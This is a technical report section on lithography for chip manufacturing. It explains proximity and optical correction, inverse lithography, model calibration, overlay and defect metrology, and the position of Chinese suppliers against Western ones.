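The electron-beam writer also needs proximity correction, because many electrons pass through the resist, scatter in the silicon and come back up several micrometres away. A line in a crowded area picks up extra exposure from its neighbours and prints too wide. In a simple model, scattered electrons add 0.6 times the direct exposure if the pattern covers all of the area around the line, and 0.3 times if it covers half. A line in the half-covered area therefore receives 1.3 times the exposure of an isolated one, so the software has to cut the dose there to 1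 / 1.3, or 77%, of the isolated line's dose. Metal in the layers underneath scatters electrons more strongly than silicon, so the fab needs different models for different layers.

Mask writers already make corrections of this kind. Micron, the software company D2S and NuFlare tested a mask writer that corrected EUV mask patterns while it wrote them, according to SPIE's 2025 programme. The widths of features down to 40 nm were within 1 nm of the expected trend. NuFlare's next mask writer will also correct for heating of the resist and for electric charge that builds up on the plate and deflects the beam. A wafer writer would have to make these corrections at a quarter of the size and also find the alignment marks from earlier layers.

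Electron beams drift, so a direct-write machine needs constant calibration. In a machine with 262,144 beamlets, each one must deliver the right current to the right place, and one that sticks on or off can leave a flaw. A mask shop can inspect a mask once and rely on it for thousands of wafers. Direct writing creates the pattern anew on each wafer, so an error can appear on one and not the next, and the fab has to inspect more wafers to catch it. Direct writing also still needs resist, etching and overlay control for every layer.

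Maskless writing with light is also slow. Nikon is developing a "digital scanner" that replaces the mask with tiny moving mirrors. Nikon expects it to match the resolution of ordinary DUV scanners but process only 0.5 to 20 wafers an hour. That could suit small batches, where the cost of a mask set matters more than speed.

China's Xizhi machine is for even smaller quantities. Zhejiang University built it for research on quantum chips, where designs change often and a lab may need only a few devices. *China Unveiled its First Commercial Electron Beam Lithography Machine* (TrendForce, 2025) reports that export controls had kept the University of Science and Technology of China and Zhejiang Lab from buying comparable foreign equipment. Xizhi could fill that gap. *China Unveils First Homegrown Commercial Electron Beam Lithography Machine* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports that it was in application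 testing in August 2025. A Chinese multi-beam writer would be far more useful to the country's chipmakers, because it could write both optical masks and master templates.

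## What does computational lithography do, and can it be done without the Western suppliers?

The equations behind computational lithography are public, and Chinese universities are adding to them. The commercial programs are harder to replace, because a fab has to fit them to thousands of measurements from its own process and then trust them on every shape in a chip. The main suppliers are Siemens, Synopsys and ASML.

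### Why an exact copy of the design prints wrongly

Diffraction removes the finest detail from the image, which rounds corners and shortens line ends. The blur from each shape also overlaps its neighbours, so the same shape prints differently in different surroundings. *MaskOpt* (Hu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) reports that at the 45 nm generation, correction software often has to account for everything within about a micrometre of the shape it is correcting.

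### Predicting what a mask will print

The software needs a forward model, which starts with a mask and predicts the printed shape:

1. Describe the mask as a map, M, with a value of 1 where light passes and 0 where the mask blocks it.
2. Calculate the brightness of the image at each point on the wafer: I = Σ wₖ × |M ⊗ hₖ|².
3. Blur the image a little more to imitate the acid spreading in the resist.
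4. Apply a threshold. Resist that receives more light than the threshold dissolves (or stays, depending on its type), and the boundary is the printed edge.

In the second step, each hₖ is a blur pattern. The symbol ⊗ means that the program replaces every point of the mask with a copy of that pattern and adds up the copies. The copies are waves, so they can cancel or reinforce each other. Squaring the total gives a brightness, and the weights wₖ set how much each blur pattern contributes.

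The formula needs several blur patterns because the scanner lights the mask from many directions. Light from different directions does not interfere, so a program could calculate one image per direction and add them up, but this is slow. *Full-chip EUV curvilinear mask optimization* (2026), by researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology and the Wuhan company Yuwei Optica, used up to 332 directions. The usual shortcut, which the physicist Harold Hopkins devised, combines the illumination and the lens into one table in advance. The software then breaks the table into "coherent systems", each with its own blur pattern and weight, and keeps only the most important ones.

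The shortcut assumes that the mask scatters light the same way whatever direction the light comes from. That assumption is less accurate for EUV masks, whose absorber is several wavelengths tall, so EUV models need an extra calculation of how light scatters inside the pattern.

The resist step can also be more elaborate. *LithoSAGE* (Jin, Xu and You, 2026) models exposure, acid diffusion, amplification and development with four short formulas. Apart from the dose, these contain six constants that depend on the resist and the process.

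### A correction by hand

Our example is a 90 nm wide trench for a wire, far from any other shape. To keep the arithmetic short, we use one coherent system whose blur is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 45 nm, which is roughly right for an immersion lens, and we ignore the resist blur. We set the brightness in the middle of a very wide opening to 1.

At the edge of a very wide opening, half of the bell curve falls on the open side, so the wave has a height of 0.5 and a brightness of 0.25, the square of the height. If the resist dissolves where the brightness is above 0.25, wide openings print at exactly the right size.

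The 90 nm trench does not. Seen from one of its edges, the opening covers only the first two standard deviations of the bell curve, or 47.7% of its area. The brightness is 0.477², or 0.228, which is too low. It reaches 0.25 only 3 nm further in, so the trench prints 84 nm wide. The correction takes two rounds:

- Move both mask edges out by 3 nm. Each printed edge moves by 3.9 nm, which is 0.9 nm too far.
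- The printed edge therefore moves 1.3 times as far as the mask edge. Move the mask edges back by 0.9 / 1.3, or 0.7 nm. The trench now prints within 0.1 nm of its target.

The opening ends up 94.6 nm wide at wafer scale, or 378 nm on the mask instead of 360 nm.

If an identical trench sits 90 nm from the original, its light adds 0.023 to the wave at the facing edge and brings the total to 0.500. That edge then prints in the right place without correction, but the outer edge still needs correcting. A fixed rule such as "widen every 90 nm trench by 4.6 nm" would therefore fail in a crowded layout.

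### Optical proximity correction

Optical proximity correction (OPC) repeats this procedure for every edge on the mask. *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI* (Mukhopadhyay, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical loop. The program cuts the outline of each shape into short segments, predicts the printed outline and measures how far each edge is from its target. It then proposes a move for each segment, rejects moves that would make the mask impossible to manufacture, and starts again. The paper's conventional version ran for 16 rounds.

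The ratio of 1.3 in the example is the mask error enhancement factor. When this factor is high, the program must make small moves, and small errors in the mask become larger on the wafer.

A mask must also print correctly when the scanner is slightly out of focus. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, at the chip company NVIDIA and the Belgian research centre imec, therefore calculated the errors at three focus settings and balanced them. Lengthening a line end so that it still prints at one setting can make it touch the next line at another. They added hammer-shaped ends to some lines, shortened others by 1 nm, and switched off part of the correction near power lines, where tiny changes to the mask had large effects. Fabs build up many such rules, and a new supplier would have to learn them.

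### Inverse lithography

OPC starts with the design and adjusts its edges. Inverse lithography searches for any mask, however strange it looks, that prints the right result. It treats this as a minimisation problem:

minimise over M: ‖Z − Zₜ‖² + penalties

Z is the predicted print and Zₜ is the target, so the first term adds up the differences over all the pixels. The penalties discourage masks that are too hard to make or whose prints change too much with dose or focus. The program replaces the sharp resist threshold with a smooth step so that it can calculate how a small change to each mask pixel would affect the total. It then changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the total, and repeats.

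The best masks often have curved outlines and assist features that an engineer would not think of. But the search can settle on a mask that no small change improves, even though a much better one exists. *Pushing the Limits of Inverse Lithography with Generative Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, 2026) points out that the result therefore depends on the starting point.

In an editorial published alongside the mask-writer paper by Matsumoto and colleagues, Shane Palmer of Nikon's American research company preferred inverse methods near a scanner's limit. But he warned that they need more measurements and more complex models, and that their masks take longer to write and inspect. He recommended ordinary OPC wherever the difference in yield is acceptable.

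The gains from inverse lithography depend on the pattern. *Curvilinear Mask Technology for Integrated Circuit Lithography* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026), a review from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, cites work by the memory maker Micron in which full-chip inverse lithography more than doubled the process window (the range of focus and dose that gives acceptable results) for contact holes. The review also reports that simple straight lines gain little in High-NA EUV tests. If the same is true of DUV, SMIC would benefit more from using inverse methods on contacts and cuts than on the long parallel lines that multipatterning produces.

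### Choosing the light and splitting the layer

The shape of the light source also affects the image, so source-mask optimisation adjusts the source and the mask together. With the mask fixed, the image is a weighted sum of the images from each direction of light, so finding better weights is fairly easy. The program can then hold the source constant while it improves the mask, and alternate between the two. One exposure can have only one source shape, so engineers usually choose it using a small set of difficult patterns, then correct the rest of the mask for that source. The scanner must be able to produce the chosen shape, so the illumination system is part of the problem for a Chinese scanner maker.

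For multipatterning, software must also assign each shape to a mask. Suppose contact holes less than 100 nm apart cannot share a mask. The program links every pair of holes that are too close, then tries to colour the holes so that no linked pair has the same colour. Each colour stands for a mask, so three holes that are each 80 nm from the other two need three masks. If the fab has planned for only two, the designer has to move a hole. The program can instead split a long shape between two masks, but how well the halves join then depends on overlay.

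Software can quickly check whether two masks are enough, even for a huge layout. Checking whether three are enough is hard in general, so programs use approximate methods. In self-aligned patterning, the software must instead find a set of starting lines and cuts that together produce the layer.

### The calibration problem

The equations do not give the right constants for a particular fab. To find them, the fab makes a test mask with thousands of lines, gaps and line ends, prints it and measures the results. Engineers then adjust the constants until the model's predictions match the measurements. According to Semiconductor Digest, each OPC model may need up to tens of thousands of these test features.

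According to a Semiconductor Digest article from the 45 nm era, printing the test wafers took under an hour, measuring them and cleaning up the data took weeks or months, and fitting the model took a few days. Software has since taken over some of the manual work, but the measurements still limit the model's accuracy. According to SemiWiki, a model cannot be more accurate than the noise in its data allows, and engineers reduce that noise by measuring the same feature repeatedly across the wafer. They also have to choose test shapes that cover what real chips contain, because a model can fit its test mask perfectly and still go wrong on an unfamiliar shape.

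The trench example shows how sensitive the correction is to differences between scanners. If the fab moves the corrected mask from a scanner with 45 nm of blur to one with 46 nm, each printed edge falls about 0.3 nm short. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report an average correction error below 0.2 nm, so a 2% difference in blur between two scanners could matter more than the quality of the correction software.

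Corrected masks are matched to the optical behavior of a particular scanner and process, according to *Tool-to-tool optical proximity effect matching* (Van Look, Bekaert and colleagues, 2008). Chipmakers can sometimes adjust a second scanner to match the first. Otherwise, they need a new correction model and new masks. A fab that replaces an ASML immersion scanner with one from Aishengna will face this choice on every critical layer, even though both scanners use 193 nm light.

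A fab that changes only its scanner can keep most of the resist model, because good models represent the optics, mask and resist separately. But it needs accurate data on the new lens and light source, which only the scanner's maker is likely to have. If the fab changes its resist at the same time, it will also struggle to tell which change caused an error.

Open-source software still needs this data. *TorchResist* (2025), an open-source resist simulator, uses standard formulas whose constants users must fit to their own measurements. Those measurements are among a fab's most closely guarded secrets, partly because they reveal how well its process works. A Chinese software company therefore needs a partner fab more than it needs new mathematics.

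### How much computing it takes

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues estimate what it would take to correct 30 full-size EUV mask layers a day:

| | Ordinary processors | Graphics processors (GPUs) |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 40,690 servers | 353 systems |
| Power | 37.6 MW | 2.9 MW |
| Machine-days per layer | About 1,360 | About 12 |

GPUs are good at calculating images because they can work on many pixels at once. But this calculation is typically only about half of the work, so even if it took no time, the whole job would run only about twice as fast. NVIDIA therefore also had to move the geometry to GPUs, including the steps that combine polygons and check mask rules. This made correction 34 times as fast on average. A neural network that generated a good starting mask halved the number of rounds and raised the figure to 57.

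The team also printed wafers at imec with an ASML EUV scanner. The new masks increased the usable depth of focus from 59 to 80 nm and cut the average error in feature size from 3.7 to 3.0 nm. Some of the improvement came from correcting for three focus settings instead of one. Ordinary processors could do this too, but NVIDIA considers that too expensive. Even with three settings, the GPU version was 24 times as fast as the old one-setting method on ordinary processors.

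A country with few advanced GPUs can still correct masks. If all 76 masks in an advanced DUV set needed as much work as these EUV layers, 5,000 ordinary servers would take about three weeks. The actual time should be lower, since many of the masks are much simpler. A chipmaker with fewer new designs than TSMC could tolerate that delay, but slow software would also hold up process development, where engineers correct the same patterns repeatedly.

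### What open research has achieved

Public research depends on small test patterns. The oldest common benchmark, from a 2013 contest, has ten pieces of 32 nm layout. A larger one, LithoBench, has about 16,000 artificial pieces of metal layers and 116,000 pieces of via layers, which connect the wires vertically. Hu and colleagues built MaskOpt from five real 45 nm designs, with 104,714 metal pieces and 121,952 via pieces. They also kept the layout around each piece, and found that neural networks predicted masks more accurately when given that surrounding layout.

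The usual score is the number of points where the printed edge misses its target by more than a set tolerance, traditionally 15 nm, or three quarters of the width of a 20 nm wire. Yang calls that overly permissive even for 45 nm chips and also tests with a 3 nm tolerance. His program generates several starting masks, improves each one with inverse lithography and keeps the best. The table compares his program with the solver from *GPU-Accelerated Inverse Lithography Towards High Quality Curvy Mask Generation* (2024).

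| Test patterns | Edge errors over 3 nm: older solver | Edge errors over 3 nm: Yang | Variation area: older solver | Variation area: Yang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts | 40.4 | 6.5 | 32,970 | 39,908 |
| Metal | 11.4 | 6.7 | 19,084 | 21,029 |
| 2013 contest | 32.8 | 25.2 | 38,612 | 40,416 |

Yang's program needs half as many rounds and makes fewer errors. But the variation area, which measures how much the print changes with focus and dose, is worse on all three sets, by 21% for contacts. A fab might not accept that trade-off. Yang also uses a simplified imaging model, as most academic work does. At 3 nm, the ten contest patterns still have about 25 errors each.

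Chinese groups are active in most parts of the field. *Curvilinear Optical Proximity Correction via Cardinal Spline* (Zheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025), from universities in Hong Kong and Guangzhou, represents curved mask shapes with a few movable control points and checks their width, spacing, area and curvature. *LithoWorld* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a rarer kind of data, real electron-microscope images of wafers. Its program suggests new process settings for a badly printed pattern. It reached the acceptable range in 88.5% of 200 test pairs, 2.5 percentage points better than the best alternative. It was trained on 173 groups of measurements, which is small compared with the tens of thousands of features a fab may use for one model.

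The most ambitious Chinese result is the EUV work from Huazhong University and Yuwei. A neural network approximates a detailed simulation of light scattering in the mask and takes 3.4 milliseconds instead of 892. In one test, its predicted sizes were within 3.5% of the simulation's, a difference of less than 0.7 nm on features about 20 nm wide. The team corrected 31.4 square micrometres in 59.7 minutes and estimates that one square millimetre would take 31.7 hours on 1,000 GPUs.

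The work is a good research result but a long way from a production tool. The paper's title says "full-chip", but a scanner's full field is 858 square millimetres, and at the same rate one layer would take those 1,000 GPUs about three years. The program also left out mask rule checks, and the researchers did not print a wafer. Its run times are not directly comparable with NVIDIA's because it solves a harder problem, with free-form curves and more detailed physics.

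### From a test pattern to a full chip

The metal pieces in MaskOpt together cover less than 0.03 square millimetres, or about 0.003% of a full field. NVIDIA and imec corrected an area of 22 square millimetres containing 1.6 billion polygons, which is still less than 3% of a field.

A full chip is also harder because rare failures add up. A field contains about 200 million squares 2 micrometres across, so a method that fails on one square in a million would leave about 200 faults on the mask. The program also has to join the squares without visible seams and obey the mask rules everywhere. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues say that earlier AI methods worked acceptably on small samples but failed to generalise to full chips. Their own network provides only a starting point for the mask, which the conventional program then checks and finishes.

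Established suppliers struggle with full-chip inverse lithography too. Siemens' *EUV full-chip curvilinear mask options for logic via and metal patterning* calls it too slow for making EUV logic chips and offers alternatives that run 4 to more than 100 times as fast with similar results. Another Siemens paper, *Fast full chip curvilinear ILT mask generation with machine learning*, says that manufacturers use the full method mainly for memory and for repairing trouble spots. A Chinese chipmaker could therefore make advanced DUV chips without matching the best inverse-lithography research, but it would need dependable OPC first.

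### The suppliers and their Chinese rivals

Siemens sells the Calibre programs, Synopsys sells Proteus, and ASML sells the software of Brion, a Californian company it bought in 2007. ASML can draw on its knowledge of its own scanners, but the other two suppliers can work with those scanners too. For example, NVIDIA and imec ran Proteus with a model they had calibrated for an ASML machine.

Western software has been common in China even for old processes. According to EEJournal (2016), the Chinese chipmaker CSMC used Synopsys's Proteus software to develop a 153 nm process, and Synopsys said it had built up a support team in China for such customers.

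Several Chinese companies now offer alternatives, but public evidence does not show that any fab uses them to make advanced chips in volume.

| Company | Best public evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Dongfang Jingyuan | A 2022 review written with an engineer from SMIC's Beijing subsidiary | Whether SMIC uses its software in production |
| Yuwei Optica | OPC software in customer testing in 2022; the 2026 EUV research | Results of the tests; any wafer data |
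| Primarius | Says "several top-tier Foundries" have validated its simulator | Which fabs, for which chips, and whether it can correct a full mask |
| Empyrean | A large range of chip-design software | Whether it has a proven OPC product |

Dongfang Jingyuan has the most promising connection to a chipmaker. *Computational Lithography Technology Under Chip Manufacture Context* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2022), which has a co-author from SMIC, uses a 14 nm process to explain OPC, source-mask optimisation and pattern splitting. The co-authorship suggests that Dongfang Jingyuan has access to people who know what a fab needs, and perhaps to calibration data. It does not show that SMIC has used the software in production.

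Yuwei grew out of Huazhong University. Chen (2022) reports in *China's software startup YWO successfully develops OPC software for computational lithography* that the company's founder, Liu Shiyuan, is a professor there and that its OPC program was being tested in November 2022. The university group has since published faster ways to calibrate resist models, which is closer to a fab's daily problems than the EUV work. On its web page *Computational Lithography*, the group says it hopes to help China become fully independent in this software.

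Primarius' *FabLitho* (2025) is a product brochure, so its claim of validation deserves some caution. The program simulates lenses and resists and finds workable process settings, which is useful for building models, but a fab also needs a program that can correct billions of polygons. Empyrean is best known for circuit-design software, which is a different product from mask-correction software.

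SMIC's 7 nm-class chips show that the company can split and correct masks for quadruple patterning. It most likely does this with Western software it already had, plus its own models and special rules. Chinese software may handle some layers, particularly less demanding ones, without anyone having announced it.

### Working with old copies

A chipmaker needs no software to keep using masks it has already made. It can also correct new designs with its installed software and existing models while the licence still works. Suppliers usually license this software for a fixed term, so a cut-off like the US halt on design-software sales in 2025 would affect customers at different times. A fab could get around the expiry date with unlicensed copies, but one that sells abroad would risk a lawsuit. No reliable public figures show how many Chinese fabs use such copies.

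An old copy of the software does not lose accuracy while the process stays the same. A fab can also use it to calibrate new models, because the package usually includes the tools for this. But the fab loses bug fixes, faster versions, support for new mask writers and file formats, and better models of effects such as scattering in EUV masks. Experienced engineers can write some of these improvements themselves, and Chinese suppliers could fill particular gaps, such as resist calibration, before they can replace a whole program.

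The supplier's engineers may be the greater loss, because they have seen similar problems at many fabs and a cut-off customer has only its own experience to draw on. SMIC could manage without them for years if it kept the same scanners, resists and etching recipes. It would need them most while replacing foreign equipment and materials, because every critical layer would then need new measurements, a new model and possibly a new mask.

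## How are layers aligned and defects found, and who makes the tools?

To align the layers of a chip, a fab measures small marks on a few wafers from each batch and sends corrections to the scanner. To find defects, it searches wafers with fast optical tools and examines the suspicious spots with slower electron microscopes. KLA, an American company, sells about half of the world's equipment for this work. Chinese companies also make most types of these tools, and customers have accepted some of them on 7 nm lines. Their record is hardest to judge in measuring overlay (how well the layers line up), which is the measurement a fab with a less accurate scanner most needs to get right.

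### Overlay and edge placement error

Overlay is the difference between the position errors of two patterns. If a wire and the contact beneath it both land 5 nm too far to the right, the overlay error is zero. If the contact instead lands only 3 nm too far to the right, the error is 2 nm.

The error varies across a wafer, so engineers boil it down to one number. *Overlay error statistics for multiple-exposure patterning* (2019) gives the formula:

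overlay = size of the average shift + 3 × standard deviation

An average shift of 0.5 nm and a standard deviation of 0.5 nm give an overlay of 2 nm. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 99.7% of them lie within three standard deviations of the average.

Whether a circuit works depends on where the edges of its features end up, so edge placement error includes width and roughness as well as overlay. *Advances in Edge Placement Error Metrology in the Era of Stochastics* (Adel and Mack, 2023) reports that engineers controlled overlay and width separately until multipatterning forced them to combine the two. Random variation now takes up more than half of the total allowance for edge placement error.

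Semiconductor Engineering's *How Overlay Keeps Pace With EUV Patterning* gives the usual overlay tolerance as 30% of the feature size. In the same article, Jan Mulkens of ASML says that leading chipmakers achieve overlay of 2 to 2.5 nm on real products, and that width errors and random local errors can bring the total to 4 or 5 nm. An older Semiconductor Digest article gives the limit on edge placement error for "5 nm" chips as only 2 nm, so comparing these figures requires knowing which errors each one includes.

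### An error budget for one metal layer

Independent errors partly cancel, so engineers add their squares and take the root:

total = √(a² + b² + c² + …)

We can estimate how much the gap between two neighbouring wires can vary in our layer of 20 nm wires with 20 nm gaps. We assume round figures, all at three standard deviations: 2 nm of overlay error each time a scanner aligns one pattern to another, 1.5 nm of width error per exposure, and edge roughness of 2 nm for EUV and 1.5 nm for DUV.

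A single EUV exposure prints both wires from the same mask, so they shift together and overlay error doesn't change the distance between them. With two DUV exposures, the scanner aligns each one separately to the layer beneath. An independent error of 2 nm in each alignment gives an overlay error of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 nm, between the two sets of wires.

| Error in the gap | One EUV exposure | Two DUV exposures |
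|---|---|---|
| Overlay between the two wires | 0 | 2.8 nm |
| Width | 1.5 nm | 1.1 nm |
| Roughness of the two edges | 2.8 nm | 2.1 nm |
| Total | 3.2 nm | 3.7 nm |

The totals are close because EUV's random noise offsets much of its advantage in overlay. But the DUV total depends heavily on the scanner. If each alignment has an error of 3 nm instead of 2 nm, the DUV total rises to 4.9 nm, almost a quarter of the gap, while the EUV total doesn't change.

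The next layer up is harder to align because its connections must meet wires from both DUV exposures. If the scanner aligns it to one set of wires, its position relative to the other set depends on three alignments. With a 2 nm error in each, the combined error is √3 × 2, or 3.5 nm. Aligning the second exposure directly to the first reduces the number of alignments to two and the error to 2.8 nm. Fabs often align the new layer to the average position of both sets instead. This works when the two sets are correctly positioned relative to each other, but if they are off by 4 nm, even perfect alignment to the average leaves a 2 nm error to each set.

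Adding the squares of the errors often overstates the combined error, because two exposures on the same scanner share some lens distortions and alignment errors, which cancel out. A fab that printed half of a layer on an ASML scanner and the other half on a Chinese one would lose much of that cancellation.

### Uneven spacers

Self-aligned patterning avoids the overlay error between neighbouring lines but has an error of its own. When the fab removes the printed lines, which have a pitch of 80 nm, the walls of film left behind (the spacers) have two kinds of gap between them. One is where a printed line used to be, and the other is between the spacers of neighbouring lines:

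- first gap = width of the printed line
- second gap = 80 nm − width of the printed line − 2 × spacer width

If the printed line and the spacers are each 20 nm wide, the gaps between spacers are all 20 nm. If the line is 2 nm too wide, the gaps alternate between 22 and 18 nm. If each spacer is instead 1 nm too thick, they alternate between 20 and 18 nm. Engineers call this variation pitch walking. Where the gaps become the wires, every other wire is narrower and has a higher resistance. Quadruple patterning repeats the process and can leave three different gap widths.

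Realigning the scanner does not help, because nothing is misaligned. The fab has to change the exposure dose, the etch or the film thickness. It must measure each kind of gap separately to know which one to change.

Spacers make smooth lines. In *Benchmarking of EUV lithography line/space patterning versus immersion lithography multipatterning schemes*, Raley, Mack and colleagues (2018) tracked roughness through quadruple patterning down to a pitch of 30 nm. The width of the finished lines varied by about 6%, because the two sides of a spacer curve together. But the gaps between lines varied by about 12%, because their two sides belong to different spacers.

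The lines still need cuts. Mulkens, Hanna and colleagues wrote in *Overlay and edge placement control strategies for the 7nm node* (2015) that multipatterning restricts designers to lines in one direction, while EUV would allow free two-dimensional layouts. Raley and colleagues count three immersion exposures for a dense metal layer, one for the lines and two for the cuts, compared with a single EUV exposure that prints the wires and their ends together. At our 40 nm pitch, a cut 40 nm wide can be off-centre by almost 10 nm before it leaves a sliver of its line or nicks the next one. Width errors and roughness reduce that margin. Cuts therefore tolerate more misplacement across the wires than a second set of lines does, but a cut misplaced along the wires can leave a connection uncovered.

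### How a fab measures overlay

Overlay tools use two main methods to measure special targets, most of them in the narrow strips between chips where a saw will later cut the wafer apart.

Image-based tools photograph the target. In the traditional design, the lower layer has a large box with a smaller resist box inside it, and software compares their centres. A light microscope can find the centre of a symmetrical box 25 micrometres wide very precisely by averaging over many pixels, even though it cannot resolve a 20 nm wire. Newer targets use two gratings with slightly different pitches, which together produce broad moiré fringes. With pitches of 400 and 420 nm, a 1 nm shift between the layers moves the fringes by about 20 nm, which is much easier to see.

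Diffraction-based tools shine light on two gratings, one above the other, and compare the beams that leave to the left and right. If the gratings line up, the beams are equally bright. A small offset makes one brighter, by an amount roughly proportional to the offset. To find the constant of proportionality, the target has two pairs of gratings with deliberate offsets of +d and −d. If the brightness differences are A₁ and A₂, then:

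overlay = d × (A₁ + A₂) / (A₁ − A₂)

With d = 20 nm and differences of 11% and −9%, the overlay is 20 × 2 / 20, or 2 nm.

A flawed target can make the same calculation give a wrong result. Suppose polishing has left the lower grating lopsided, which adds 1 percentage point to both differences. They become 12% and −8%, and the tool reports 4 nm. If the fab adjusts for that reading, it introduces a new 2 nm error.

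Even a sound target can be shifted by a different amount from the chip's own patterns. Target gratings have pitches of several hundred nanometres, while the devices have pitches of 20 to 30 nm, according to Mulkens. Light from coarse and fine patterns takes different paths through the lens, so lens imperfections shift the patterns by different amounts. Etching can also tilt them differently. Chipmakers measure this offset with electron microscopes and subtract it, but they have to repeat the work when the process changes, as it would if they replaced a scanner.

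Targets are also too big to put everywhere. *Calibration-based overlay sensing with minimal-footprint targets* (2021) gives their typical size as 20 to 100 micrometres on a side and notes that sparse sampling leaves the overlay between them uncertain. The paper tests a target made of four nanoparticles that is only 400 nm across. About 2,500 of these would fit in the area of a 20-micrometre target, but the technique is still at the research stage.

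### Corrections forward and back

The fab first measures overlay after developing the resist, while it can still reprint the layer. A high-volume fab may check six wafers from every lot or every other lot, with a lot usually holding 25 wafers. It may need two to four overlay tools for each EUV scanner.

Software then fits the measurements to a model of what the scanner can adjust. The simplest terms are a shift, a rotation and a change in magnification. These must be precise, because turning a field by a tenth of a millionth of a radian moves its end, 16.5 mm from the centre, by 1.65 nm. Modern scanners also make more complicated corrections for distortion in the middle of a field as they scan, and these need more measurement points.

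The corrections go back to the scanner for the next lot. The fab can also measure where the pattern ended up after etching and use the result when it prints the next layer on the same wafers. The scanner's own sensors map the height and alignment marks of every wafer before exposure. ASML and STMicroelectronics have combined these maps with machine learning to predict overlay on wafers that no overlay tool has measured.

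Some of the software needed to do this with a Chinese scanner already exists. *2025年年度报告摘要* (2026), the annual report summary of the Shenzhen toolmaker Skyverse (中科飞测), describes a program that combines data from different brands of scanners, overlay tools and electron microscopes to calculate corrections, which the scanner must still be able to carry out.

### What a less accurate scanner costs

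Chipmakers can use measurements to correct errors that repeat, such as a lens distortion or a steady drift, but not errors that change at random from one wafer to the next.

To correct the steady part of a scanner's error, the fab has to find the average error, and the uncertainty in that average falls with the square root of the number of wafers measured. Finding the average to within 0.5 nm takes 4 wafers on a scanner with a random error of 1 nm (again at three standard deviations) and 36 on one with a random error of 3 nm. Thirty-six wafers is more than a whole lot, so the fab would have to combine several lots, and the scanner might drift in the meantime.

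Even then, the next wafer from the worse scanner can land 3 nm off. If the fab reprints anything more than 2 nm off, about one reading in 22 will fail, compared with practically none on the better machine. Adjusting the scanner after every wafer won't fix this if the errors are purely random, because subtracting the last wafer's error from the next one adds a second random error to the first, increasing the spread from 3 to 4.2 nm.

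Multipatterning increases the number of pairs of patterns that must be kept aligned. Counting the layer beneath, one exposure makes one pair, two exposures make three, and three exposures make six.

Overlay figures for Aishengna's immersion scanner are unavailable, so the best official indication of overlay on Chinese production machines is a December 2025 contract for a simpler KrF scanner from SMEE. Tom's Hardware reports that the contract specifies an overlay of 15 nm. That is adequate for the machine's 110 nm features but much too coarse for 20 nm wires.

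Scanners are even less able to correct random errors within a chip. A scanner can shift, turn or stretch a field, but it can't move one ragged edge by 2 nm without moving the one next to it. To reduce those errors, the fab needs a better resist, more light or a smoother etch. As random errors take up more of the error budget, less remains for overlay and width errors, so the scanner and the measuring tools must meet tighter limits.

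### Measuring width and shape

A fab measures the width of a line with a scanning electron microscope called a CD-SEM (CD stands for critical dimension). A fine electron beam sweeps across the line and knocks electrons out of it. More come out at the edges, so the edges look bright in the image, and software measures the distance between them.

The image is noisy because each pixel collects few electrons. A stronger dose would help, but it shrinks the resist lines the fab is trying to measure. The noise also makes lines look rougher than they are:

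measured roughness² = true roughness² + noise²

True roughness of 1.5 nm and noise of 1 nm give a reading of 1.8 nm, which is 20% too high. In experiments by Raley and colleagues, the measured and corrected values for width variation differed by up to 62%. One co-author works for Fractilia, which sells software for removing this noise, but the effect is real. A fab that ignores it may spend money smoothing lines that are already smooth enough.

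A CD-SEM images lines from above, so it reveals little about their height or the slope of their walls. Fabs measure these with optical scatterometry. The tool shines light of many wavelengths on a grating and records how much of each is reflected. Software calculates the spectrum that lines of different widths, heights and slopes would produce, then looks for the best match. This is quick and does no damage, but two different shapes can produce nearly the same spectrum, so the result depends on the accuracy of the model. The result is also an average over many lines. A target 20 micrometres wide contains 500 lines at a 40 nm pitch, so one broken line barely changes the reading.

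### Searching a whole wafer

Optical inspection tools find defects such as broken lines by photographing the wafer and comparing each chip with its neighbours. Bright-field tools collect the light that the surface reflects, and dark-field tools collect the light that defects scatter to the side. Neither can resolve the finest wires, but a break or a particle may change the brightness enough for the tool to detect it. An electron beam shows much finer detail and can also reveal some buried electrical faults, because a disconnected wire charges up, which changes its brightness in the image.

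The trouble is speed, since a wafer has about 700 trillion 10 nm pixels. 精测电子's *2026年半年度报告* (2026), the half-year report of the Wuhan toolmaker Jingce, gives an imaging speed in the hundred-megahertz class for its CD-SEM, or roughly 100 million pixels a second. Skyverse says that optical inspection can be over 1,000 times as fast as an electron beam under the same conditions. Those two figures give a rough estimate:

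| Method | Time for a whole wafer | Share covered in one hour |
|---|---|---|
| Optical | About 2 hours | About half |
| Electron beam, one pass | 82 days | 0.05% |
| Electron beam, eight passes to reduce noise | 1.8 years | 0.006% |

Pixels 50 nm on a side would cut all these times by a factor of 25 but would miss smaller defects. A single electron beam would still take more than three days to scan the wafer. A hundred beams in parallel could cover the wafer with 10 nm pixels in about 20 hours, so toolmakers are developing multi-beam inspection.

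Fabs therefore divide the work between optical and electron-beam tools. Optical tools scan large areas and list possible defects, many of them harmless. An electron microscope built for defect review then images each one. Jingce says its model can take up to 6,000 images an hour. At that rate, a list of 3,000 would take half an hour. Fabs use electron-beam inspection to search small areas where engineers already expect defects.

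Random failures can be too small for optical tools to detect and too rare for electron-beam tools to find reliably. If a wafer has one such defect, an hour-long electron-beam search has about a one in 2,000 chance of finding it. Engineers therefore have to estimate the failure rate from special test patterns or wait for the electrical tests.

### The established suppliers

Chipmakers and mask shops spent more than $18 billion on metrology and inspection equipment in 2025, 15% more than the year before, according to Yole Group's *+15% in 2025*. Optical tools account for about three quarters of the market and electron-beam tools for less than a fifth. Skyverse quotes figures from the research firm VLSI that put sales of overlay tools at $910 million in 2024, or 6.3% of the total, compared with $2.8 billion for bright-field inspection.

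KLA had more than 49% of the market in 2025, and the top five (KLA, Applied Materials, Lasertec, Onto and ASML) had 78.8%, according to Global Market Insights. 24/7 Wall St.'s *KLA Is Gaining Share as AI Chip Complexity Drives Up Yield Costs* (2026) says that KLA's share is more than four times that of Applied Materials, its nearest rival. The four companies behind KLA therefore had less than 30% between them, so the smallest of the four and every company outside the top five each had less than 7.5%.

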